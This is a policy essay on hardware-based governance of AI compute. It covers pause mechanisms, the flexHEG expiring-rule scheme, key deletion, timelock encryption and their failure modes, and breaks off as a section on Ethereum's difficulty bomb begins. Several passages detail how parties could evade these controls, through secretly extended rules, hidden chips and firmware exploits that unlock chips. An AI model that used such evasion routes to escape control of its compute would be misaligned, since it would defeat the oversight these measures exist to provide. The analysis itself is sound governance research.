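*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, published by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues eight months after Buterin's essay, also calls for the ability to pause AI, but would let a regulator or treaty body use it more selectively. That authority would license individual hardware operators. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse it if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, had links to a barred user, or fell under new export controls. The authority could therefore shut off one owner's chips alone, which Buterin's design tries to make impossible.

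In another respect the power is narrower, because the halt would apply only to training runs above a set amount of computation. To keep up with better algorithms, the report recommends that an expert panel revise this threshold regularly and that regulators be able to change it quickly. If the panel kept lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, the restriction would reach smaller and smaller projects without anyone voting to widen it.

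The report calls the halt temporary but sets no end date for it or for the authority that imposes it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the report's models, took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

### Would countries keep to it?

Coinlive reported an exchange between Buterin and an early critic, who called the idea naive without military enforcement and was sure such enforcement would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but thought it less difficult than other ways of pausing AI because countries would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began. After that, a country that wanted to defect would have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation, instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

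Buterin's scheme works well for a pause of a few weeks but less well for one of two years, which would give a country with its own chip factories plenty of time to make chips without the restriction. The incentive to defect also grows as everyone else stops more completely. After a 99% cut, an owner who unlocked chips with 1% of the world's former computing power would control half of everything still running. Buterin also describes a single trusted chip, so an attacker might have to defeat only one component, rather than the thousands in Petrie's design.

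Forgery would also do more damage than with separate licences, because one forged notice would work on every chip. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that in early December 2026 the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography after recent advances in the field. If all three bodies used the same signature method and someone broke it, that person could publish valid notices for every future week, and the power to pause would end worldwide. If each body used a different method, a forger would have to break all three.

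Buterin has continued to support the general idea. In December 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, Buterin replied that instead of slowing AI immediately, people should build a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90–99% if the risks became more acute.

His objection to letting one side control AI has since hardened. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, published in November 2026, Buterin (2026) argued against a plan that the writer Scott Alexander had defended. Under the plan, safety-minded companies would race ahead, agree a pause among themselves at the critical moment, and release a safe AI just before their rivals caught up. Buterin replies that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, though he says he has only medium confidence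 about all of this. The shared notice applies that principle to chips, since nobody could impose a pause on others and escape it. But three institutions would still make the decision, and most people affected by a pause would have no say in choosing them.

He has also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes as physically splitting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) between jurisdictions. If the model needed every part to run, each jurisdiction would have the same veto as one of his three signers, but over one model instead of all industrial AI hardware. Buterin also favours public access to model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so halting the hardware is one of the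 few controls that could still stop such a model, at least in data centres.

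## Chip rules that lapse every few months: the flexHEG proposal

The flexHEG proposal would let signers decide what AI hardware may do, whereas Buterin's three signers would decide each week only whether it may run at all. A flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks and limits its work. Its rules would expire every few months, and the chip would lock unless new signatures arrived.

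David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, came up with the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo, invited funders and engineers to take it up and set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, a three-part report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, set out the design in detail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. The expiry scheme is in an appendix to the third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which considers how rival states could share control of the rules.

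### A processor that checks the chip

Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could verify what the AI chip did and enforce rules about its use. For verification, the processor would sign statements about the chip's work, such as that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. The owner could show these statements to a rival government without revealing the model. For enforcement, the processor would block work that breaks the rules. A rule might forbid training runs above a certain size unless the model passes safety tests. No such processor could enforce every rule. It couldn't tell, for example, whether someone searching for software flaws wants to repair or exploit them.

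A secure enclosure would surround both chips. If its sensors detected a break-in, it would wipe the secret keys inside, and it could also blow a large number of tiny fuses to disable the AI chip for good. (The 2024 memo suggested nanothermite, an incendiary material, as another option.)

New rules would arrive as signed firmware updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the report, gives a short program for checking them. The program skips duplicate signatures and those from anyone not on the list of signers, and accepts the update once it has counted enough valid ones. An update can also replace the list of signers or change how many must sign, so the current signers could transfer their power to others.

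One processor in one enclosure is easier to harden than Petrie's thousands of separate blocks. But Ansari points out that it is a single point of failure, and that the published designs don't address how much it would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne think an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million might deploy a version in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing machines. They estimate that if chip makers had to build it into new designs, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for those chips to displace the older ones in frontier AI development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would meanwhile keep running with few or no guarantees.

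### Three months at a time

Aarne and Petrie call the parties who sign the rules "approvers" and expect them to be a few major states or blocs. Their basic configuration works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts each approver's public key into the guarantee processor during assembly.
2. All the approvers must sign any new rules.
3. Each update states its own lifetime, for example three months, which the device tracks with an onboard clock.
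4. If the lifetime runs out before the owner installs another update, the device locks down or falls back to a more restrictive set of rules.
5. Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current rules.

The approvers can choose a different lifetime for each version. The first versions might last only a month, so that bugs don't persist for long, and later ones could last longer. If AI started to develop very quickly, the approvers could shorten the lifetimes again.

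Unanimity makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. But it also means that the approver least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can get, and adding approvers makes agreement slower. Smaller states could share a single approver's seat. The main alternative is a vote in which k of n votes pass new rules. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change, since the others could otherwise slow down a type of chip or model that mostly one state uses. (They put the blocking share at n − k votes, which is one too few.)

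Suppose there are five approvers, A to E. New rules need five signatures and an extension needs three. The current rules limit the size of training runs and expire on 31 March. In February A proposes a lower limit, and E refuses to sign. Without the extension option, every chip would lock on 1 April, and E could demand major concessions in return for its signature. With the option, A, B and C can extend the current rules to the end of June, so the chips keep running under the existing limit even though E won't sign.

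It now takes three approvers to block an extension of the rules. If C, D and E all refuse, A and B can't extend them alone, and every chip locks.

Three approvers could also cheat. Suppose all five sign the lower limit in March, but A, B and C also secretly sign an extension of the old rules. They load the extension in some of their data centres, where the chips cannot detect that newer rules exist. A, B and C then train larger models while D and E obey the lower limit.

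If one signature were enough to extend the rules, the chips would lock only if all five approvers refused, so the hostage problem would almost disappear. But any approver could then cheat by secretly extending the old rules for itself. E could also openly freeze the rules by vetoing every change and signing an extension every three months.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Fewest approvers who can lock every chip | Fewest who can secretly extend old rules |
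|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The lifetimes therefore keep the rules current without ending anyone's authority. Aarne and Petrie see it as an advantage that rules bind states until everyone agrees on new ones, because a weaker state could then rely on a stronger one's promises.

The extension makes the scheme even less like a sunset clause, because extending a rule takes fewer signatures than adopting one. Suppose D and E dislike an emergency limit but sign it because it lasts only three months. A, B and C can then extend it for years without them. D and E can't repeal it, because repeal takes all five signatures. If they persuade C to stop extending it, the chips lock, which is worse for them than the limit was.

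### Three remedies for secret extensions

Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies for the cheating, which they think approvers could combine.

The simplest option is to require more signatures for an extension, but this brings back the hostage problem. With only three approvers, even under a simple majority rule, two of them can threaten to lock every chip unless the third gives in. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome that leverage if the two used it to demand safer AI or a fairer share of its benefits.

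Another remedy is for chips to report, in a signed message, which version of the rules they are running. Rollback protection would stop an owner from installing the new rules, reporting them, and then going back to the old ones. But it would also stop a state from undoing stricter rules once it had installed them, so a rival could wait until everyone else had installed them and keep its own chips on the old version. The reports would reveal the delay only after the others could no longer go back.

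Chips that have disappeared can't report. A government could claim that some were lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as violations require less computing, the first part of an AI agreement to fail would be finding hidden chips. They say satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Anyone who kept a few thousand chips on the old rules would therefore have a fair chance of hiding them.

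Aarne and Petrie suggest that each chip could also need its own operating licence, which governments would refuse for any missing chip. This would help, but it would let governments turn off particular owners' chips, a power that a common set of rules doesn't give them. States would also want proof that nobody had secretly licensed the missing chips, and Petrie and colleagues say that proving a licence doesn't exist is harder than proving that one does.

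The third remedy is to keep each approver's private key in its own guarantee processor. That device would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting updates or extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The approvers would also need to be confident that no copy of a key existed outside its device.

### A minimum that nobody can take away

When a chip's rules expire, it could fall back to a restrictive baseline ruleset that always permits some computing, instead of locking completely. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights and suggest two kinds of permitted work. A small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside world could run anything, because it would be too small to do much harm. Larger groups could run specific jobs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as answering users' questions with a particular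 model that has passed safety checks.

The baseline limits how much the approvers can forbid, since no signature could take it away, but it doesn't limit how long they can keep a ban in place. A generous baseline would give any hostage-taker less leverage, because most everyday uses of AI would continue after the rules expired. Aarne and Petrie think such a baseline might make extensions unnecessary. States might accept majority voting on new rules if they could fall back to the baseline whenever they lost a vote, though major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

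The baseline is hard to get right because it has to be permanent. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a security flaw in it without the chip owners' cooperation. It also has to permit enough to be useful, but not so much that the approvers have little left to govern. Permanently approving a model is risky too, because people may not discover what it can do until years later. For these reasons, early flexHEGs would probably have no baseline, and expiry would mean a full lockdown.

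Another option is to treat the hostage problem as desirable and let chips keep running only if every approver agrees. Aarne and Petrie think some people could find this justified, given that the whole world would bear the risk of AI development. It would be more practical if the veto applied to research chips, while chips that run finished models for hospitals or power grids had a baseline to fall back on. But the veto would limit only what the approvers can do together, and it would let any one of them stop AI research for as long as it likes, much like a signer in Buterin's scheme.

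### Rules about future rules

In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) listed what a device must do to count as flexHEG. The signers should be able to change its rules perhaps every ten minutes, so that they can respond to an emergency. A quorum should be able to change the quorum, so that one country could start the scheme and others join later. There should be no secret way to shut an owner down. An update should also be able to restrict all later updates irreversibly, so that the signers could credibly promise never to use the device for certain purposes.

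The last of these would be a real limit on authority. Two months later, in the overview that Dalrymple co-wrote, Petrie and colleagues judged it "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. Somebody would first have to invent a formal language for writing rules and use it to define ideas such as "backdoor" or "kill switch" exactly. Each new set of rules would then have to be checked against those definitions by a bottom layer of firmware that no update could change, and that firmware would have to be almost perfect from the start. Even if all this worked, the people with the power to make rules might choose not to limit themselves.

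An end date should be much easier to define than a backdoor, since the bottom layer would only have to compare a date with a clock. But the date would have to be in that unchangeable layer. The basic configuration has no such layer, so the approvers could delete any end date they wrote into their rules if they all agreed.

Aarne and Petrie consider a simpler restriction, a ratchet, under which the rules can only loosen. It doesn't need complex firmware. If the approvers don't force anyone to install updates, owners will install only the ones that give them more freedom.

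A ratchet might suit the aftermath of a serious AI accident, if governments agreed that the danger was real but disagreed about its extent. The first rules would ban all large computations, and later updates would add exceptions for those that had proved safe. At first the restricted chips might go only into data centres that run approved models, and research might move onto them later.

Under the ratchet, the approvers can no longer tighten the rules or add new kinds of control. They also can't lock chips by refusing to sign, because the rules no longer expire. They can still refuse to loosen the rules, in which case the original ban lasts as long as the chip. The ratchet also stops them from forcing owners to install a security repair, or from lowering the size limit if better algorithms make smaller computations dangerous.

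### A commitment that ends by itself

The closest thing to a sunset clause in the flexHEG reports is a suggestion that takes up only two paragraphs of an appendix. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an owner could commit its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time. Nobody, including the owner, could cancel the commitment early, and other parties could check that the owner had made it. The rules would then lapse at the end of the term unless the owner committed again.

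Two rival states could exchange matching commitments without giving anyone power over both. They would agree to renew some time before the old commitments expired, so that each would have some warning if the other failed to renew. Neither would want to go first, so they could take turns, each committing a few of its chips at a time.

The approvers' rules couldn't lapse in the same way, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. If a chip ran freely whenever its rules expired, an owner could escape them by not delivering the next update. When outsiders renew rules against the owner's wishes, the chip therefore has to lock down on expiry, or at least fall back to restrictions the owner would want to avoid, just as Petrie's embedded off-switch has to stop the chip by default. A binding commitment avoids this problem because only the owner can renew it.

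### A state that has unlocked its own chips

Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver secretly finding a way around the mechanism on its own chips. It could then use its signature against everyone else.

If extending the rules required every approver's signature, a state whose own chips would keep running without an extension could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would lock within three months. Letting a majority extend the rules would prevent this.

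It would not prevent a quieter version, in which the state lets the others extend the old rules but vetoes any change to them. The other states' chips continue to run, but under limits that the cheat no longer obeys. In the five-approver example, the four honest states can't loosen the rules or remove the cheat from the list of approvers, because either update needs all five signatures. If they let the rules expire, their chips lock. They would have to find their own way to break the locks or start making chips without them. Letting any four of the five approve changes would allow the honest states to loosen the rules, but it would also allow any four states to impose rules on the fifth, which is why major states would want a veto.

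How serious this is depends on how the cheat unlocks its chips. Opening enclosures one at a time would be slow, and others might notice, but exploiting a firmware flaw could unlock very many chips almost at once. Aarne and Petrie say the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could make shared rules unacceptable to many key states.

### Is verification alone more stable?

The alternative is an agreement that uses flexHEGs only for verification. The chips would report what they had done but wouldn't block anything, and states would respond to violations in other ways, including by abandoning the agreement. Aarne and Petrie conclude that such an agreement would probably be more stable, as long as verification was enough to deal with the risks that led to it.

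They support the argument with a simple model of two rival states. If both keep to the agreement, each gets a value of 1. If one breaks it, a race begins. Three numbers then determine whether breaking it pays:

- W is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
- d is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, which counts as 0.
- q is the chance that the state that broke the agreement first wins, if there is no catastrophe. Losing also counts as 0.

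Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if W × (1 − d) × q is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie take W as at most 1.5 and d as at least 10%. At those limits, the condition becomes 1.35 × q < 1, so the agreement holds as long as q is below 0.74. A state would need roughly a three-in-four chance of winning to gain by cheating, and they think fast detection would make such good odds very unlikely.

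The value of d comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10% because they are considering a world without coordination and also count lesser catastrophes, such as a great-power war. If d is 5%, the threshold falls slightly, to 0.70.

The assumption about W matters more and has less support. Aarne and Petrie say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put W anywhere from 2 to 10. At W = 2 and d = 10%, the threshold is about 0.56, so a state would cheat at little better than even odds. A greater danger can offset this, since raising d to 33% brings the threshold at W = 2 back to about 0.75.

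They also say that the agreement is stable for any q once d exceeds 1/W, but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. The two formulas agree only at W = 2, and the difference is large for ambitious states. At W = 4, the chance of catastrophe must exceed 75%, not 25%.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it is, because most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would drop from 0.74 to about 0.68 with their other numbers unchanged. Getting the leading state to join is harder still. At W = 1.5 and d = 10%, a state that already had an 80% chance of winning would prefer to race. It would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions.

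The model doesn't calculate q for either type of agreement, so the preference for verification rests on a separate argument. Under verification alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can drop its own restraint immediately, which keeps q close to one half. Under enforced rules, the honest state's chips remain locked while the cheater builds a lead, so q is higher. This seems right if someone can break the locks, but if nobody can, enforced rules prevent the violation altogether.

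Enforced rules would also be safer if a state could gain a decisive advantage from a violation lasting a few hours, because detection would then come too late. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such a fast advantage particularly plausible.

With verification alone, no approver could lock another state's chips, so there would be no such power that needed to expire. Petrie and colleagues favour a similar arrangement to protect privacy, with verification, perhaps binding commitments, and no forced updates. But the agreement could collapse overnight, because every state would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could use them for forbidden work as soon as it stopped trusting the others.

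## Ending the power to license: deleted keys, dated unlocking and replacement chips

Some governments may want the power to stop chips, but only for a limited time. None of the three chip proposals includes a way to end that power on a set date. Petrie discusses destroying the signing key, but as an attack. The other methods combine existing parts, such as licence counters, one-way fuses and time-locked encryption, but nobody appears to have published a chip design that does this to end the power to license.

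### Deleting the key

The power to sign licences ends if every copy of the private key is lost or deleted. In the embedded off-switch design, this would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie recommends keeping backups, strictly controlling physical access to them, and using hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and sign with them.

With k-of-n signing, n − k + 1 holders can destroy the key by deleting their shares, the same number needed to block a licence. In a 5-of-7 scheme, it is enough for three holders to really delete their shares, even if the other four keep theirs, as long as no backups of the deleted shares survive.

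If the three refuse to sign, they might later change their minds, and the chips would restart. Nobody could undo the deletion of three keys, so three saboteurs could permanently disable every chip. A government that feared this would insist on backups of the keys, and then it could no longer be sure that deleting three had ended the power to license.

### Licences signed in advance

The signers could keep the chips running for a while by signing a stock of licences before they delete the key. If each licence lasts a day, each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip would need 730 licences to cover two years.

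Petrie's main design rules out signing licenses in advance, because the issuer can't predict a block's random nonces. Signing every possible nonce at a trillion signatures a second would take about ten billion billion years.

Petrie's variant with counted nonces does allow it, because the issuer can list all 730 of a block's nonces before the chip leaves the factory. A chip with 1,000 blocks would need 730,000 signatures, or about 47 megabytes at 64 bytes each. A million chips would need 730 billion signatures, and the issuer would have to produce about 280,000 a second to finish in a month.

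The earlier firmware design could work too, since its licences have rising serial numbers instead of random nonces. If a chip had 100 spare fuses for recording used licences, each licence would have to last a little over a week. The stockpile of licences would be intentional here, whereas Petrie treats stockpiling as an attack on that design, because an owner could use saved licences to keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing new ones.

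If the owners receive all 730 licences on the first day, the signers can't refuse anyone once they have deleted the key, and the chips have a two-year life. If a custodian keeps the stock and hands out one licence a day, the custodian can still refuse an owner but can't create a 731st licence. The custodian's power therefore ends when the licences run out, but the chips stop working then too.

Owners would lobby for a larger stock of licences at the start, because nobody could sign more at the end. Their case would be reasonable, since a block loses its remaining allowance whenever the chip powers off. One restart a month over two years would waste about 12 of the 730 licences (24 restarts, each losing half a day's allowance on average), and nobody could replace them.

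The signers might also cheat by secretly signing extra licences or keeping a copy of the key. A hardware limit would prevent this. If each block had exactly 730 antifuses for counting licences and stopped permanently when it had used them all, no later signature could restart it, even one made with a surviving copy of the key.

### Can anyone prove that a key is gone?

Without a limit like that, the power ends only if no copy of the key survives, which is very hard to prove. Two cryptocurrency projects have had a similar problem with secrets they needed only once.

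Zcash is a digital currency with private payments. Before its launch in 2016, its developers had to compute a set of public numbers, and anyone who obtained the matching secret, which they called "toxic waste", could have counterfeited coins. According to Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, six participants in different places each created one piece of the secret, so that the whole never existed in one place. An attacker would have needed all six pieces, so the secret was safe if at least one participant honestly deleted theirs. NCC Group, a security company that took part, explains that a single trusted party could have created and destroyed the secret instead, but the profits from counterfeiting might have tempted that party to keep it.

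Each participant bought a new computer, removed its wifi and Bluetooth radios before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. They moved data in and out on write-once DVDs, which an intruder couldn't erase. Fortune (2017) described the organisers cutting up one of the computers with an angle grinder and burning the pieces, in case traces of the secret remained in its memory.

The organiser still conceded that there was "no way that we can actually prove" they had done what they said, since all six could have colluded and staged the videos. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who was sceptical of the ceremony before joining it, later gave a talk about it titled *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*.

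Ethereum's developers responded to this kind of doubt by letting almost anyone take part. They needed public numbers for a mathematical scheme called KZG, and the Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions over 208 days in 2023. Some people contributed many times through linked accounts, so there were fewer participants than contributions, but one honest participant was again enough. Fourteen contributions drew their randomness from unusual sources, including a satellite, a chemical explosion and a dog's dinner. Anyone can check the public transcript, but it can't show that the participants deleted their secrets. Those who took part have the best reason to trust the result, because they know whether they deleted their own.

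It would be much harder to prove that a licensing key had been destroyed. The ceremony secrets existed only briefly, on machines that some participants used for nothing else, whereas a licensing key has to work every day for years, on equipment that technicians repair and replace, with backups in several buildings. Someone could have copied it at any time, and a video of the last machine burning wouldn't prove that nobody had. By the time the key was due to be destroyed, its holders would also know exactly how much power it gave them.

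The chance that the secret survives also depends on how many shares the signing rule requires. Suppose each holder independently has a 50% chance of actually deleting their share. In a six-person ceremony that needs all six shares, the secret survives only if nobody deletes theirs, a probability of 1 in 64, or 1.6%. In a 5-of-7 scheme, it survives if at least five holders keep their shares, a probability of 29 in 128, or 23%.

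Over several years, the holders would probably change as well. A group can issue new shares of the same private key when members join or leave, which avoids changing the public key on the chips. But any five shares from an older set can still rebuild the key. If the group issued a new set each year for five years, at least three holders would have to delete their shares from every set. On the same assumptions, the chance that the key survives rises to 72%. (This is probably too pessimistic, because someone who honestly deletes one share is likely to delete the next.)

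A key would be easier to destroy if it had never left one tamper-resistant device, such as the guarantee processors that Aarne and Petrie suggest for approvers' keys. But without backups, accidental damage to a few of those devices could disable every chip.

### Unlocking the chips instead

The authority can also end if its key becomes useless. If the chips stop checking licences on a set date, or if the private key becomes public, it no longer matters who kept a copy, and the chips keep working. It is also much easier to prove that a key is public than that every copy has been deleted, because anyone can test a public key.

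One mechanism would be a fuse that permanently bypasses the licence check when it blows. Published designs instead use one-way changes to disable chips. In Petrie and Aarne's design, for example, a flexHEG disables its chip after tampering. Petrie's off-switch would need a separate unlocking fuse for each block, because a shared fuse would give an attacker a single target.

Deciding what should blow the fuse is harder. If blowing it requires a signed order from the issuer, the issuer can withhold the order. If the fuse blows after the block has used 730 licences, the issuer can refuse to supply the last one, though that would also stop the chip. If the fuse depends on a clock in the chip, the owner can try to set the clock forward. The signal has to come from something that neither the issuer nor the owner controls.

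The signal only has to prove that the end date has passed. Under Buterin's scheme of weekly notices, chips must also detect an owner who presents old evidence to make the date seem earlier. An owner waiting for the end date has no reason to do that.

### Timelock encryption

Timelock encryption keeps a message unreadable until a chosen time. *tlock* (2023) describes a practical version that relies on drand, a network that publishes signed random numbers at regular intervals. A coalition of independent organisations called the League of Entropy runs the network.

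Drand runs in numbered rounds. In quicknet, its current network for timelock encryption, each round takes three seconds, so a date two years away is about 21 million rounds ahead. At each round's scheduled time, the members jointly sign its number, and that signature unlocks every message locked to that round.

The method uses a pairing, a function e that takes two points on elliptic curves and satisfies e(aˣ, bʸ) = e(a, b)ˣʸ. Let H be the future round number converted into a point, and let g be a fixed public point.

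1. The League has a secret number s, divided among its members, and publishes gˢ.
2. The sender picks a random number t, publishes gᵗ, and computes e(H, gˢ)ᵗ, which equals e(H, g)ˢᵗ. The sender scrambles the message with this value and then deletes it, along with t.
3. On the chosen date, the League publishes its signature, Hˢ.
4. Anyone can now compute e(Hˢ, gᵗ), which also equals e(H, g)ˢᵗ, and unscramble the message.

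Before the date, a reader has gˢ and gᵗ but not s or t, and there is no known practical way to compute the value from them. The League never has to see the message or know that it exists. Its members can't keep one message locked without withholding the signature from everyone, just as Buterin's signers can't keep a public notice from one owner.

A licensing authority could lock its private key in this way on the first day and publish the locked key. On the end date anyone could read the key, and owners could then sign licences for their own chips. The chips would need no clock or extra circuits. But the authority would lose control of every chip with the matching public key at once, including smuggled ones, so it would need a different key for each generation of chips.

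A chip could instead have drand's public key and a round number built in, and blow its unlocking fuse when the owner presents drand's signature for that round. This would keep the licensing key secret, but the circuit needed to check drand's pairing-based signatures would probably be larger than Petrie's compact signature checker.

### Checking what is inside

A dishonest authority could lock up a meaningless number, and nobody would find out until the end date. Aragon ZK Research's *TimeLock Cryptographic Service* offers a way to check. The service is designed to publish a public key now and the matching private key on a set date. Several participants each contribute a secret number, and the sum of these numbers is the private key. Each participant shows that they have locked up the right number as follows:

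1. The participant publishes the public key for their secret number.
2. They split the secret into two random parts that add up to it. They publish a public key for each part and timelock both parts.
3. A checker confirms that the two public keys combine to give the participant's public key, and then picks one part at random.
4. The participant reveals how they locked that part, so the checker can open it and confirm that it matches its public key. The other part stays secret, and one part alone reveals nothing about the whole.
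5. They repeat this with new random splits.

If a participant has locked a wrong number in one part of a split, the checker has an even chance of picking that part. To make the secret unrecoverable, a cheat has to do this in every split and escape detection every time. With k splits, the chance of escaping is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a trillion for 40 splits. The service can also replace the live checker with a calculation that makes the choices from the published data. A cheat could then keep trying in private until the choices came out right, so k would need to be larger, perhaps 100.

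Nobody can know the private key early if at least one participant has deleted their secret and most of drand's members are honest. The Zcash ceremony also relied on at least one honest participant. This method wouldn't suit an ordinary licensing key, because somebody has to sign with that key before the end date. But a chip could accept signatures from either a licensing key that the authority uses every day or a release key that nobody has until the end date.

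The release key would avoid most of the problems of destroying a working key, since each participant would need their secret only once. Rival governments could all take part, and each could be sure that the others hadn't secretly kept the release key, because that government would know it had deleted its own piece.

The service is still at an early stage, and its developers warn against using its keys for real encryption. Users could choose a date up to ten years ahead, which would be enough for most chips, but the designers would have to choose it before manufacturing started. If they created a release key in 2027 for the start of 2032, and the chips were on sale from 2029 to 2031, the first buyers would need licences for three years and the last buyers for only one.

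Nobody could postpone the release if AI looked more dangerous in 2031 than it had in 2027. A government worried about AI might refuse to build the mechanism for that reason.

### Who could open the lock early, or keep it shut

If enough of drand's members colluded, they could compute all its future signatures and open any timelocked message immediately. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, quicknet started with 22 nodes (the computers that sign) run by 18 organisations. If just over half the nodes must sign, as in the network it replaced, 12 nodes could open a message early and 11 could keep it shut by refusing to sign. Since some organisations ran more than one node, as few as eight organisations might have controlled 12 nodes. drand more recently said the League had 15 member organisations.

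McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a flaw in the software that drand released in June 2024. A rogue member might have been able to send commands on behalf of the others, remove them from the group, and lower the number of signatures required until that member alone could recover the secret key. Another member found the flaw in February 2025, and the developers released a repair the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody had exploited it, because an attack would have been obvious. But if someone had recovered the key, they could have opened every message ever locked to that network, and nobody could have locked those messages again.

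A large quantum computer could also open the messages early. This adds little risk if the chips use ECDSA, which the same computer could break anyway.

The opposite problem, a network that shuts down before the end date, has already come up. In March 2023 the League launched fastnet, and drand (2023) announced timelock encryption on it later that month. Within months, the developers learned that fastnet's signatures didn't follow a forthcoming technical standard. This wasn't a security flaw, but the League voted to replace the network. Romailler (2023) warned in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that the members would delete their key shares when fastnet closed, and that nobody would then be able to open a message locked to a later date.

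If an authority had locked its licensing key to fastnet for ten years, its power would no longer have had an end date. It could have locked the key again on another network, but only if it still wanted its power to end. Even a willing authority couldn't have relocked a release key, because nobody would have had the key.

The League also postponed fastnet's closure. Romailler gave the date as December 2023, but that October drand (2023) expected it in the first quarter of 2024. In a later notice, drand told users to move by 31 October 2024. The League couldn't simply contact the people affected, because anyone can use its signatures without its knowledge.

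Permanently destroying fastnet's key would also have required deleting shares from before the network shrank. The League planned to reduce the network from 21 nodes, 11 of which had to sign, to 14, eight of which had to sign. At least seven of the 14 would have had to delete their new shares, and at least 11 of the original 21 their old ones.

An authority could divide the release key among three timelock networks so that any two together could recover it. A single corrupt network then couldn't release the key early, and the key could still be recovered if one network shut down. This would work only if the networks had different members, because otherwise the same people could control two of them.

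### Starting the power again

An end date in a chip can't stop someone from creating a new licensing power. The company that signs the chip's firmware is in the best position to do so. Even on a chip with an embedded off-switch, it could issue an update that imposes a separate licence check after all the blocks have unlocked. Owners could decline the update, but they might then miss later security repairs. To rule this out, the company would have to destroy its firmware signing key. The destruction would be as hard to prove as any other deletion, and nobody could repair the firmware afterwards.

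The chip's designer and its factory can also put new keys into new chips without the previous signers' consent. A state can order any of these companies to act. It could let one licensing power end on time, then require the same kind of licence check in the next generation of chips as a condition of sale. It would probably need help from other states because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, no single state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. They suggest that countries could deliberately keep production divided so that no state or bloc could make such chips alone. A new licensing regime would then need wider agreement.

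### How long the old chips matter

Putting new keys in new chips wouldn't affect chips that had already unlocked. How much this limits a renewed authority depends on how long the old chips stay in use and what share of the world's computing power they provide.

Petrie's calculations are based on an assumed chip life of five years, and companies use similar periods in their accounts. In 2025 Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five. These figures are accounting estimates, and many chips could run for longer. Others fail early, and O'Gara and colleagues note that operators of large clusters have to replace failed units periodically. A chip that needed no licence might also be worth keeping for longer than usual.

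The old chips' share of computing power would fall quickly even if none of them wore out. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips is doubling every 10 months. If that continued and nobody scrapped anything, the chips in use on a given day would provide 44% of the total a year later, 19% after two years and 1.6% after five.

An authority that wanted to stay in power could therefore have factories switch to a new key before the old chips unlocked. If they switched two years before, about 81% of computing power would still need licences on the unlocking date. If they waited until that date, no chip in use would need a licence, and the new chips would take almost two years to reach 80% of total computing power. By giving each new generation its own five-year term, a government could keep most computing under licence indefinitely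 while honouring every end date.

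## Ethereum's difficulty bomb: a deadline in code that was repeatedly moved

No AI chip has yet reached a built-in end date, so evidence on how people treat such dates has to come from other systems. From 2015 to 2022, Ethereum, the blockchain that Buterin co-founded, had a deadline in its rules. If nobody changed the rules in time, the network would slow down and eventually freeze. Ethereum's developers and users moved the deadline six times.

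### A puzzle that gets harder on schedule

Until September 2022, Ethereum relied on proof of work, in which computers called miners raced to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner added the next block and earned ether, Ethereum's currency. The mining difficulty determined how many guesses the puzzle took on average. The software raised the difficulty when blocks came too quickly and lowered it when they came too slowly, which kept the average time between blocks at 13 or 14 seconds.

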